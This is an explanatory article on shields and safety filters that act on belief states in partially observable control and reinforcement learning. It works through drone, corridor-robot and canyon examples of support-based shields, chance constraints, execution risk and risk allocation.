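# Shields and safety filters defined over belief states under partial observability

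## What is a belief state, and what does a safety filter do with it?

A safety filter checks each action an automated system proposes and blocks or changes any that could lead to harm. Engineers add such filters to drones, cars and learning agents whose own decision rules have no safety guarantees. Much of the theory assumes that the filter has the exact state of the world, such as the machine's position and speed and the location of every obstacle. Real machines rely on sensors, which are noisy and miss things. One way to handle this is to run the filter on a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system might be in.

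### The model behind the belief

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model in which actions change a hidden state by chance and the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots a turn and sometimes takes a corridor for a corner. Their POMDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O) with six parts:

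- S is the set of states of the world, for instance the places where the robot could be.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of observations the agent can receive.
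- O is the observation function. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The first four parts alone make an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always sees the state. Safety work also requires an unsafe set of states that the system must not enter.

A belief b assigns a probability b(s) to every state s. The office robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and keeping only the most probable state would discard one of those possibilities. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the belief as the agent's subjective probability and also as a sufficient statistic, meaning that if it is properly computed, no further detail of the agent's past actions and observations would add information about the current state.

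### Updating the belief

After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces its belief b with a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s gives the predicted probability of each new state. The factor O weights that probability by how likely the state was to produce the observation, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

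Take a drone in front of a passage that is either clear or blocked. It starts with a 20% belief that the passage is blocked. In each time step a clear passage becomes blocked with probability 5%, and a blocked one stays blocked. The drone's camera reports the wrong answer 10% of the time. Now the camera reports "clear":

| Step | Blocked | Clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old belief | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Predict | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
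| Weight by the reading "clear" | 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.024 | 0.76 × 0.9 = 0.684 |
| Normalise (divide by 0.708) | 0.034 | 0.966 |

One reading has cut the probability of a blocked passage from 24% to 3.4%. A second "clear" reading one step later would cut it to about 1%, provided the camera's errors are independent. If the same patch of glare causes both readings, the second adds little information. The update takes both the independence assumption and the 10% error rate from the model without checking them.

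### A drone, a wall and a Gaussian

For positions and speeds the sum becomes an integral, and a common shortcut is to keep the belief Gaussian, so that a mean and a covariance describe it completely. As Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains, the Gaussian form is exact when the dynamics are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, and the algorithm that then does the updating is the Kalman filter. (Despite its name it only estimates the state and blocks nothing.)

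The smallest useful example has one dimension. A drone flies along a line toward a wall at 2 metres. Its true position is x, and its belief about x is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, both in metres. The unsafe set is every x of 2 or more. The belief then gives the following probability to a collision:

Pr(x ≥ 2) = 1 − Φ((2 − m)/s)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With m = 1 and s = 0.5, the wall is two standard deviations away and the probability is 2.3%. If the drone advances to m = 1.5 and s stays the same, the probability rises to 15.9%. If the drone stays at m = 1 and s shrinks to 0.25, the probability falls to about 0.003%, so reducing uncertainty about the drone's position can lower the probability as effectively as moving away from the wall.

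A command to move shifts m, and any randomness in the motion raises s. A position reading pulls m toward the reading and lowers s. In the linear Kalman filter, how far s falls depends on the sensor noise the designer assumed, not on whether the readings agree with the predictions. A drone whose position sensor is worse than its designer assumed therefore ends up with the same small s as one whose sensor is as good as assumed.

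### What the filter does

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, find the same three parts in nearly every design. A monitor checks whether the proposed action is safe, an intervention scheme changes the action if it is not, and a fallback policy, such as braking, is available to keep the system safe afterwards. The monitor has to look ahead because harm can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a drone that has not hit anything is still unsafe if it is flying too fast to avoid an obstacle. A safe set therefore contains only those collision-free states from which some policy can avoid harm from then on. The filter's job is to keep the system inside such a set.

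A simple case with incomplete information is a robot in an unmapped room. The filter rejects any move that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space it has already found to be free. This works even when most of the room is unknown, provided the robot's position estimate is exact and the perception system never marks an occupied region as free.

In discrete models, such a filter is usually called a shield. It computes the allowed actions from a model of the environment. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish pre-shields from post-shields. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. For the drone at the wall, a pre-shield would offer only moves up to a certain length, while a post-shield would let the drone propose any move and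 shorten the long ones. Pre-shielding leaves the decision with the learning algorithm, which must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing agent, but it can slow exploration, and it interferes with learning if the agent credits a reward to the action it proposed instead of the one the shield carried out.

Either kind can be absolute, allowing only actions that carry no risk in the model, or probabilistic, allowing a small risk. A good filter is also permissive, meaning that it blocks few safe actions. A robot that never moves won't hit anything, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers would return it.

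A good state estimate does not replace a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) gave some learning agents only a state estimator and others a shield as well. The agents without a shield still made unsafe choices, because an estimator uses past observations and does not check what an action could lead to next.

### Why a filter for a known state fails on an estimate

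A filter designed for a known state can be unsafe when it is given an estimate instead. Control engineers use the term certainty equivalence for acting as if the estimate were the true state. This approach is provably optimal in one classical setting (linear dynamics, quadratic costs, Gaussian noise), but that result concerns average cost, not whether the system stays within a collision limit. If the drone's belief has m = 1.9 and s = 0.5, a filter that uses only m calculates 10 centimetres of clearance, even though the probability of a collision under that belief is 42%.

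Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give two reasons for the failure. By the time the filter intervenes, the true state may already be one from which no action can avoid harm. The estimation error also changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it later. They simulated 2,000 flights of a quadrotor past an obstacle, with only its position uncertain and the wind blowing in the worst direction. Every flight without a filter ended in a collision, as did 70.8% of those with a filter built for a known state. A filter that accounted for the estimator's uncertainty reduced this to 1.55%, or to zero with a larger safety multiplier. In a second test, with a simulated car and no adversarial disturbance, the car still collided in 61.3% of runs with the known-state filter, due to estimation error alone.

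Adding a fixed safety margin helps considerably, but it can make the filter intervene more often. In the car test, the largest margin prevented all collisions, but the filter intervened in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the uncertainty-aware filter. In a pursuit game, fixed margins left collision rates between 4% and 11%. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that margins with fixed parameters do not adapt when the estimate gets worse, while a stricter condition that does guarantee the original safe set may have no solution, especially when the error is large.

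### Three ways to filter on a belief

The first family of shields tracks only the belief support, which is the set of states with probability above zero. It allows an action only if no state in that set leads to unavoidable harm. In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent moves along a row of four cells, and each move fails one time in ten. After two moves east without reaching the goal, the belief assigns probabilities of 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736 to the three remaining cells. A support-based shield treats all three alike, so it does not need exact probabilities, only a model that includes every transition and observation that can occur.

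Filters of the second family use the probabilities in the belief to enforce a chance constraint, which requires the probability of harm to stay below a stated limit, either at each step or over a whole period. With a limit of 5%, the drone at m = 1 and s = 0.5 may stay where it is but may not advance to 1.5 metres. A chance constraint suits the Gaussian belief better than the support does, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every position on the line and a strict support-based filter would therefore find no safe position.

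The third family comes from control theory. A barrier function is non-negative on a safe set, and a condition on its rate of change prevents the system from leaving that set. When the state is known, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each instant to find the action closest to the proposed one that meets the condition. A belief barrier function takes the belief as its argument instead of the state. For the drone, it would be a function of m and s, and the filter would control both.

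### Believed risk and real risk

Industrial safety standards define risk as the severity of a possible harm combined with its probability, as Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, set out. Filters on beliefs mostly settle severity in advance, by drawing the unsafe set, and then work with probability alone. That probability comes in two versions. For a given history of actions and observations, a proposed action, a rule for choosing later actions and a time horizon:

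- Believed risk is the probability of harm computed from the system's own belief, and so from its own model of dynamics and sensors.
- Real risk is the probability of harm given the same history under the process that actually generates states and observations.

In the blocked-passage example, suppose that flying into a blocked passage means a crash. After the first "clear" reading, the believed risk of flying on is 3.4%. Suppose also that the camera actually errs 30% of the time and the rest of the model is right. The weights for "blocked" and "clear" become 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and 0.76 × 0.7 = 0.532, so the real risk is 0.072/0.604, or 11.9%. A filter with a 5% limit uses the believed risk and lets the drone through, working as specified. A single crash would not expose the error, since crashes would also happen occasionally if the 3.4% were correct.

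Kaelbling and colleagues noticed the same gap with rewards. To plan with beliefs, they average the reward over the belief, and they concede that the agent then seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that the estimator is built from a correct model, so the belief matches the true probabilities. If the reward is replaced by a function that is one on unsafe states and zero elsewhere, the average becomes the believed probability of being in an unsafe state. The same defence applies to this probability, and it also depends on a correct model. Paudel and Borquez write that a positive safety value in their own filter "certifies only the belief". Their bound on real collisions is a probability of at least 98.9%, at each instant, that the vehicle is not in collision. This bound assumes that the estimator's errors are Gaussian with the covariance the estimator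 reports.

The filter therefore certifies a statement about the belief, but harm depends on the actual state of the world. How far can the actual risk exceed the risk computed from the belief, and what would a designer have to know about the belief to keep the two close?

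## How does a shield work if it tracks only which states are possible?

A support-based shield allows no risk, so it does not need the probability of each possible state. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) develops a version of this idea that several later shields use.

### Updating the support

Let B be the current support. After action a and observation o, the new support is

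B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

The updated support contains every state that the system could have reached from the old support and that could have produced the observation. Bayes' rule gives the same set if one records only which probabilities are above zero. Storing the support takes one bit per state.

The observation that will follow an action is not known in advance, so the action has several successor supports, one for each possible observation.

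### The winning region

A support is winning if some policy keeps the system out of the unsafe set forever, whatever happens by chance. The winning region is the set of all winning supports. In principle, one can find it by elimination:

1. Start with every support that contains no unsafe state.
2. Delete each support from which every action has at least one successor support outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

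The shield then allows an action only if all of its successor supports lie in the winning region. Junges and colleagues usually also require the system to reach a goal with probability one, since otherwise a robot could satisfy the specification by going round in circles. Their shield keeps the goal reachable, and an agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach it, though this can take arbitrarily long.

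Two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing, because harm has probability zero exactly when no chain of possible transitions leads to it. Any subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy still works when fewer states are possible. A program therefore only has to store the largest winning supports.

### A corridor with two cells that look alike

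Take a robot in a corridor of four cells. South of cell 2 is a pit, and south of cell 3 is the exit.

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wall to the south | pit to the south | exit to the south | wall to the south |

At each step the robot tries to move east, west or south. The move either succeeds or leaves it where it was. Its sensor correctly reports "west end" in cell 1 and "east end" in cell 4, but it reports "middle" in both cell 2 and cell 3. These are the successor supports:

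| Support | East | West | South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1} | {1} or {2} | {1} | {1} |
| {2} | {2, 3} | {1} or {2} | {2} or pit |
| {3} | {3} or {4} | {2, 3} | {3} or exit |
| {2, 3} | {2, 3} or {4} | {1} or {2, 3} | {2, 3}, exit or pit |
| {4} | {4} | {3} or {4} | {4} |

All five supports are winning. The shield blocks south in {2} and {2, 3} and allows everything else. A robot that starts in {2, 3} can still get out. It goes east until the sensor reports "east end", then west until it reports "middle". It must now be in cell 3, so the shield lets it go south. Approaching cell 3 from the west doesn't work, because the robot can't tell whether a move east from cell 2 succeeded. Whether the shield allows a move south when the sensor reports "middle" therefore depends on the robot's earlier moves and readings.

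Now suppose that cells 1 and 4 are also pits. The support {2, 3} contains no pit, but every action from it might end in one, so the first round of elimination deletes it. The second round deletes {2}, because its only remaining action, east, leads to {2, 3}. Only {3} is still winning. A robot that could see its own cell would be safe in cell 2, since it could go east until it reached cell 3 and then leave.

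### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the first support contains the true starting state. If the support contains the true state at one step, the update keeps the next true state, because that state is reachable from the current one and produced the observation. This requires the model to contain that transition and that observation. The support then always contains the true state. The shield never lets an unsafe state into the support, so the system never enters one, and believed risk and real risk are both zero.

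The proof uses no probabilities, so the corridor table is the same whether a move fails half the time or once in a million attempts. The proof does require a complete graph, meaning that every transition and observation that can really occur has a probability above zero in the model.

Carr and colleagues prove that if the system only has to avoid the unsafe set, the model may include extra transitions that never occur, because these just make the shield stricter. (The sentence introducing this theorem reverses the inclusion, but the formal definition is correct.) If the system must also reach a goal, the model needs exactly the right set of transitions, because an extra one could create a route to the goal that doesn't exist in the real system. Both results assume the observation model is correct.

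A missing transition is much worse than an extra one. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot forgot that moves can fail. The robot is in cell 2, tries to go east and reads "middle". Under the model, it must now be in cell 3, so the support becomes {3} and the shield allows south. If moves actually fail 10% of the time, the robot has a 10% chance of still being in cell 2. Going south at that step then carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, instead of the zero risk that the model implies.

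A shield without probabilities is overconfident when the true state has dropped out of its support, as happened here. Sometimes an observation exposes the error. If the robot tries east once more, the faulty model predicts "east end", so a reading of "middle" would leave the support empty, proving the model wrong. But a nonempty support that lacks the true state gives no warning, and in this example the robot can fall before any observation contradicts the model.

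### Tests with learning agents

Carr and colleagues tested these shields in six small grid worlds. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a maze of traps without knowing its starting cell or how far each move will take it. In Refuel, a rover must reach the far corner without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. The other four involve dodging or intercepting moving robots, or collecting rocks that may be dangerous. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute. Five deep reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE) then learned in these worlds, choosing only among the allowed actions when the shield was on.

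The violation counts are for REINFORCE, averaged over the six worlds. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros are unsurprising because the simulated worlds contained exactly the transitions in the shield's model. They confirm that the software works, but they are not evidence that anyone could write down a complete graph for a real robot.

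The last two rows show the switch-off tests, in which the agent learned with the shield for 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either at once or gradually, with the shield applied less and less often. An agent that could never take a forbidden action has never been penalized for one, so it has little reason to avoid such actions later. Phasing the shield out exposes the agent to some of those penalties while the shield still prevents most accidents. Even then, the agent caused a few violations after learning, so a shield used only in training doesn't guarantee safety afterwards.

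The shield also made learning faster in most cases. In Obstacle, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. The agent learns more from episodes that end at the goal than from episodes that end in a trap. Refuel was an exception when episodes were very short. Unshielded agents risked running out of fuel and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shield made the rover turn back to recharge.

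### The number of supports

The method's first drawback is computational. A set of n states that look alike has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, each of which is a possible support. The smaller Obstacle world of Junges and colleagues has only 37 states but about 1.1 billion supports, and a version with 65 states has about 3 × 10¹⁷. Updating the support during operation still takes little computation, but computing the winning region in advance is hard.

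Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies (2015) pointed out in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* that the standard construction always searches for a policy of exponential size, even though a little memory is often enough in practice. Junges and colleagues build on this with a program that works backwards from the goal, using a solver for logical formulas to look for simple policies that depend mostly on the current observation. Later policies can switch to ones already found, so the winning region grows step by step. Stopping early does not compromise safety, because a partial winning region only makes the shield stricter. The program finished all 12 test models within 13 minutes each, including one with almost 10²⁶ supports. A direct search over supports finished only three of them within its time and memory limits.

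*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) puts the shield inside POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating thousands of possible futures. POMCP represents the belief by sampled states, or particles. The shield can check only the action the planner is about to take, or also every action in the simulated futures. Both versions avoided all unsafe states in the tests, but checking the simulated actions too usually gave higher returns. In one Refuel model, the average return was −262 when the shield checked only the next action and 905 when it checked them all. When the shield checks only the next action, the planner still estimates that action's value from simulated futures in which it later does something unsafe.

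To handle larger models, Sheng and colleagues also divide the state space into parts, such as the rooms of a building. They solve the room with the goal first, then treat safe entrances to it as goals for the neighbouring rooms. This worked on a model with 1.2 million states, for which computing a single winning region took longer than the one-hour limit. The planner needed only about 1.4 seconds per step. However, the combined region can be smaller than the true winning region, because the method misses strategies that have to go back through an earlier room.

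Even when the graph is complete, particles can still miss a possible state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that a sampled belief can overlook unsafe states, and they rely on having enough particles to avoid this. They drew 10,000 from the initial distribution. A sample of that size would miss a state with a probability of 1 in 100,000 about 90% of the time, and averages over ten runs would hardly ever reveal the resulting accidents. Since the winning region already comes from an explicit model, one remedy would be to track the exact support alongside the particles.

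In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) also divide the model, but they give each part its own shield and support. The agent may take only actions that all the local shields allow. Carr et al. prove that no allowed sequence of actions enters the unsafe set. The proof doesn't show that the local shields will always agree on at least one action.

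They claim an improvement in scale of two orders of magnitude, but their table shows less. The largest Refuel model that the undivided method finished had 1,201 states, compared with 4,609 for the divided method. The figures were 9,690 and 49,235 for the robot interception task, and only 257 and 401 for Obstacle. In the largest evasion task, the undivided method could not build the model in time, so no ratio can be computed. The local shields had no violations during learning. The comparison figures for agents with no shield and with a single shield are identical to those from 2023, so they add no new evidence.

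All of these methods list individual states, which is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, instead describe the support by a formula with a few memory variables. In their example, a robot must pass through a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. Early on, a beacon gives the robot one height reading, which is exactly 1 too high or 1 too low. The robot stores the reading as w and adds its later movements to it. Its true height is then w − 1 or w + 1, and it never finds out which. It moves until w is 1.5, so its true height is 0.5 or 2.5, both of which are inside a door.

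The formula has to be precise enough for some strategy to pass the check. "Somewhere between w − 1 and w + 1" would also be true, but that range includes the wall between the doors, so every strategy would fail. The algorithm therefore derives candidate formulas from the exact sets of possible states over a few steps and tests whether they support a strategy that is safe forever. If they don't, it repeats the process over more steps.

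Their program, Verena, solved 29 of 30 problems with continuous states and actions, either by finding a safe strategy or by proving that none exists. The median time was 15.6 seconds. On a larger set of 45 problems it solved 44, while a version that remembered only the last three observations solved 27. The search may never terminate, and the current program handles only linear arithmetic. It produces one controller rather than a list of allowed actions, although its set of winning memory values could be used to build a shield. It also depends just as much on a complete model. If the beacon could be off by 2, the same strategy would bring the robot to the wall at a height of −0.5 or 3.5, missing both doors.

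### Sensors that rule nothing out

The second drawback is that the support may never shrink. A state leaves the support only when the shield receives an observation that the state could not have produced. If every state can produce every observation, however rarely, no observation rules out any state.

The drone in front of the possibly blocked passage has such a sensor. Its camera is wrong 10% of the time, so a reading of "clear" is possible in both states. Even after a thousand "clear" readings, the support is still {blocked, clear}, so a support-based shield would never let the drone through. The corridor robot would have the same problem if its sensor occasionally gave a random reading. Since any move can fail, cell 2 would never leave the support once it was there. The shield would then always block south, and the robot would keep moving safely up and down the corridor. If the end cells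 were also pits, the robot would have no allowed move from {2, 3}. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, whose test cases include an aircraft taxiing by camera, also warn that such a shield can be too conservative to use.

Even with a good sensor, the shield treats a very unlikely accident the same as a likely one. In Carr and colleagues' Evade world, where an agent must escape a faster robot, the shield blocked actions that would very rarely have caused a collision, and it barely improved the agent's results.

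A designer could make the shield more permissive by treating rare readings as impossible, but this deliberately removes edges from the graph. If a sensor errs independently in 1% of its readings, the probability of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. Any error could remove the true state from the support, yet the risk calculated from the support would still be zero. Calculating how much risk the designer has accepted requires the probabilities that this shield leaves out.

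## How do shields and planners limit the probability of harm?

A shield that uses the probabilities in the belief can let the drone through its passage. The simplest rule allows an action if its believed risk is at most a fixed limit d. After one "clear" reading, the believed risk of flying on is 3.4%, so with d = 5% the drone may fly on. With d = 1%, it has to wait for a second "clear" reading, which brings the risk just under 1%.

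*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that work with probabilities, for agents that can see the state. Such shields judge each action separately, usually assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which this approach fails. The example can be read as a car journey with three stretches. On each of the first two, the car can take a safe road or a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash. On the third, the only road has a 10% risk.

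Suppose the limit is 20%. Taking the first shortcut and then driving as safely as possible carries a risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so the shield allows it. If the car gets through, the same calculation gives 19% for the second shortcut, so the shield allows that too. Because the second check leaves out the risk the car has already taken, the shield lets the car take both shortcuts, with a total crash probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

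### A step, a run or an average

A limit on the risk of each step can allow a much higher risk over a whole run. Like the 1% sensor errors above, a 1% risk per step grows to about 63% over 100 independent steps. To keep the risk of the whole run at 1%, the designer would have to allow only about 0.01% per step. If instead one hidden fact decides the outcome of every step, such as a wall that is closer than the map shows, a 1% risk per step could leave the risk of the whole run as low as 1%.

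Some planners limit the expected cost of a run instead. Say that each step inside a no-fly zone costs one point, and the limit is 0.5 points on average. One plan enters the zone for a single step in half of all runs. Another enters it in only 1% of runs but stays for 50 steps. Both cost 0.5 points on average, yet the probability of entering the zone is 50% for the first plan and 1% for the second. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, therefore argue for limiting the probability itself. They make the same objection to the common practice of subtracting a large penalty from the reward for each violation, which discourages accidents without setting a limit on them. (The two kinds of limit do coincide if the first violation costs one point and later ones cost nothing.)

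### Execution risk

A chance-constrained POMDP sets a limit Δ on the probability of entering the unsafe set during a run. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect the limit. To do this, it has to compute the execution risk, which is the probability, under its current belief, of at least one harmful event between now and the end of the run. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived this quantity in *RAO*.

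Let r be the believed probability that the present step causes harm. The run is safe if the present step is safe and the rest is safe too:

1 − ER(b) = (1 − r) · Pr(safe later | safe now)

What happens later depends on the next observation o. Let bₒ be the belief after the agent has taken into account both o and the fact that the present step was safe. Then

Pr(safe later | safe now) = 1 − Σₒ Pr(o | safe now) · ER(bₒ)

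Substituting this into the first equation gives the recursion:

ER(b) = r + (1 − r) · Σₒ Pr(o | safe now) · ER(bₒ)

The execution risk is the present risk plus the probability of continuing times the risk from that point on. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) proves the same recursion step by step for agents that can observe the state.

In a worked example, a drone flies three legs through a canyon. The wind is gusty with probability 10% and calm otherwise, and it doesn't change during the flight. Each leg has a 20% chance of ending in a crash if the wind is gusty, and no chance if it is calm. The drone has no wind sensor, but every leg it survives is some evidence that the air is calm.

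| Leg | Probability of gusts, given no crash so far | Risk of this leg | Execution risk from here on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.00% | 4.88% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.63% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 1.33% | 1.33% |

We fill in the last column from the bottom up. The value for leg 2 is 1.63% + 0.984 × 1.33% = 2.94%, and the value for leg 1 is 2% + 0.98 × 2.94% = 4.88%. A direct calculation gives the same result for leg 1, because the wind is gusty in 10% of flights and 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of those end in a crash.

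Observations lower the execution risk if the policy uses them. Suppose the drone reads a wind gauge after the first leg, the gauge is right 90% of the time, and the drone lands if the reading is "gusty". The execution risk then falls from 4.88% to 2.3%, but on 9% of all flights the drone abandons the flight even though the air is calm.

The recursion also gives the remaining risk limit. With Δ = 5%, the first leg uses 2 percentage points, so the risk of the continuation, averaged over the possible observations, may be at most (5% − 2%)/0.98, or 3.06%. A planner that replans after every leg has to carry this reduced limit forward. If it resets the limit to 5% for each plan, it has the same problem as the shield in the car journey.

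The algorithm of Santana and colleagues searches forward through possible actions and observations. Its estimate of future risk is never too high, so it can discard a branch as soon as the estimate exceeds the limit. They demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out that if the user stops the search early, the policy found so far may be much riskier than the algorithm indicates, because the estimates for the unexplored parts may be too low. The algorithm also considers only deterministic policies. If the choice is between a plan with no risk and a plan with a 10% risk, a 5% limit rules out the risky plan, while a randomised policy could meet the limit by using each plan half the time.

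### Adding up the risks

A planner can use less computation by applying the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. In the canyon, each leg taken separately has a risk of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, so the bound for the flight is 6%. With a limit of 5%, the planner would reject the flight even though its execution risk is only 4.88%.

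The union bound may be too cautious, but it never understates the risk, however the events depend on each other. Treating the legs as independent, which gives 5.9% in the canyon, can understate it. For example, a robot might have to cross two bridges, exactly one of which will collapse under it. Each crossing has a 50% risk, so the independence formula gives 75%. The true risk is 100%, which is what both the union bound and the recursion give.

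### From a limit to a safety margin

With a Gaussian belief, a limit on the probability of harm becomes a distance. For the drone flying toward the wall at 2 metres, the limit requires

1 − Φ((2 − m)/s) ≤ d

Let z be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability d, so that Φ(z) = 1 − d. The condition then becomes (2 − m)/s ≥ z, or

m ≤ 2 − z · s

Suppose a drone is approaching a wall at 2 metres, its belief about its position is a normal distribution with standard deviation s metres, and the shield allows a collision probability of at most d. The mean of the belief must then stay at least z standard deviations from the wall, where z depends on d. At d = 5%, z is 1.64, so the drone may advance to 1.18 metres if s = 0.5, or to 1.59 metres if s = 0.25. At d = 0.1%, z is 3.09, and the drone with s = 0.5 must stop at 0.45 metres. This margin is exact if the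 belief is correct, but too small if the real errors are larger than s.

A control program can handle this rule easily because it has the same form as an ordinary constraint on m, with the wall moved closer. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, s doesn't depend on the readings, so the planner can compute the margin for every future step before the vehicle sets off.

A limit on a whole flight still has to be divided among its steps. Earlier methods gave each step an equal share, which Ono and colleagues found needlessly cautious. They let the planner choose the shares, a technique called risk allocation. For example, suppose a flight has ten steps, a total limit of 1% and s = 0.1 metres, and only one step passes close to a wall. Equal shares give every step 0.1% and a margin of 31 centimetres. The planner could instead give 0.91% to the step near the wall and 0.01% to each of the others.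 This shrinks the margin near the wall to 24 centimetres and increases it to 37 centimetres elsewhere, where the drone has plenty of room. The total risk is still at most 1%, by the union bound.

The main example is a small passenger aircraft flying from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, passing through a scenic area on the way. The passengers accept at most a 0.001% risk of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. For a single step and a straight boundary, this limit requires a margin of 4.3 standard deviations. Without obstacles, choosing the shares of risk and the route together is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle well. Obstacles make the problem harder because the planner must also search over which side of each obstacle to pass.

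### Beliefs made of particles

A Gaussian is a poor fit for a belief with two peaks, such as when the office robot may be on either of two floors. A planner that uses particles instead can estimate the risk as the fraction of particles in the unsafe set. Ono and colleagues describe an earlier method, Particle Control, that chooses a plan by testing it on all the sampled futures at once. With infinitely many samples it finds the optimal plan, but computing time limits how many it can use.

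With 500 particles, the smallest nonzero risk the planner can estimate is 0.2%, so a limit of 0.1% means that no particle may be unsafe. Sampling error can also let through actions whose risk is slightly above the limit. If an action has a 2% risk under the belief and the limit is 1%, a planner with 500 independent particles will still admit it about 6.5% of the time, when five or fewer particles happen to be unsafe. This error is in addition to any error in the belief itself. More particles reduce it, but only slowly when the risk is small. At a risk of 0.001%, the planner needs a million particles for an average of ten to be unsafe.

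### Averages over future observations

Execution risk is an average over what the sensors may report next. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that this average can hide a very dangerous case. In their example, three observations are equally likely, and the robot's probabilities of being safe after them are 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The average is 0.7, so the action satisfies a constraint that requires at least 0.7, even though one time in three the robot will find that it is probably in an unsafe state.

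They also object to how the recursion handles the belief. At each step it removes the unsafe states and carries only the safe part forward. But the expected reward depends on the whole belief, so the planner needs two different predictions of the next observation. The beliefs it checks for safety may also differ from those the robot will hold.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A drone that is still flying hasn't crashed, so its belief should exclude the crashed states anyway. But a drone can enter a no-fly zone without detecting it, and the recursion leaves out the readings it then receives inside the zone. The total probability of ever entering the zone is still correct, but the recursion doesn't describe the drone's situation after it enters.

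The alternative that Zhitnikov and Indelman propose sets a limit for each future belief:

Pr( every future belief gives at least δ to the safe states ) ≥ 1 − ε

The outer probability is taken over the possible observations, and δ applies to the states within each belief. With δ = 0.7 and ε = 0, the planner rejects the action in the example because one of the three beliefs assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the safe states. The method carries the whole belief forward, including its unsafe part, and uses the same predicted observations for safety and reward. In simulations, it ran much faster than a chance-constrained planner and avoided collisions equally well.

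The probability of an accident grows with the number of risky steps, so their argument is less convincing when they count it as a defect that a limit on the whole run becomes harder to meet as the run gets longer. With δ = 0.99 and ε = 0, their constraint can accept a run of 100 independent steps that each have a 1% chance of harm, which gives the whole run a 63% chance of harm. A designer who cares about both problems could impose both constraints.

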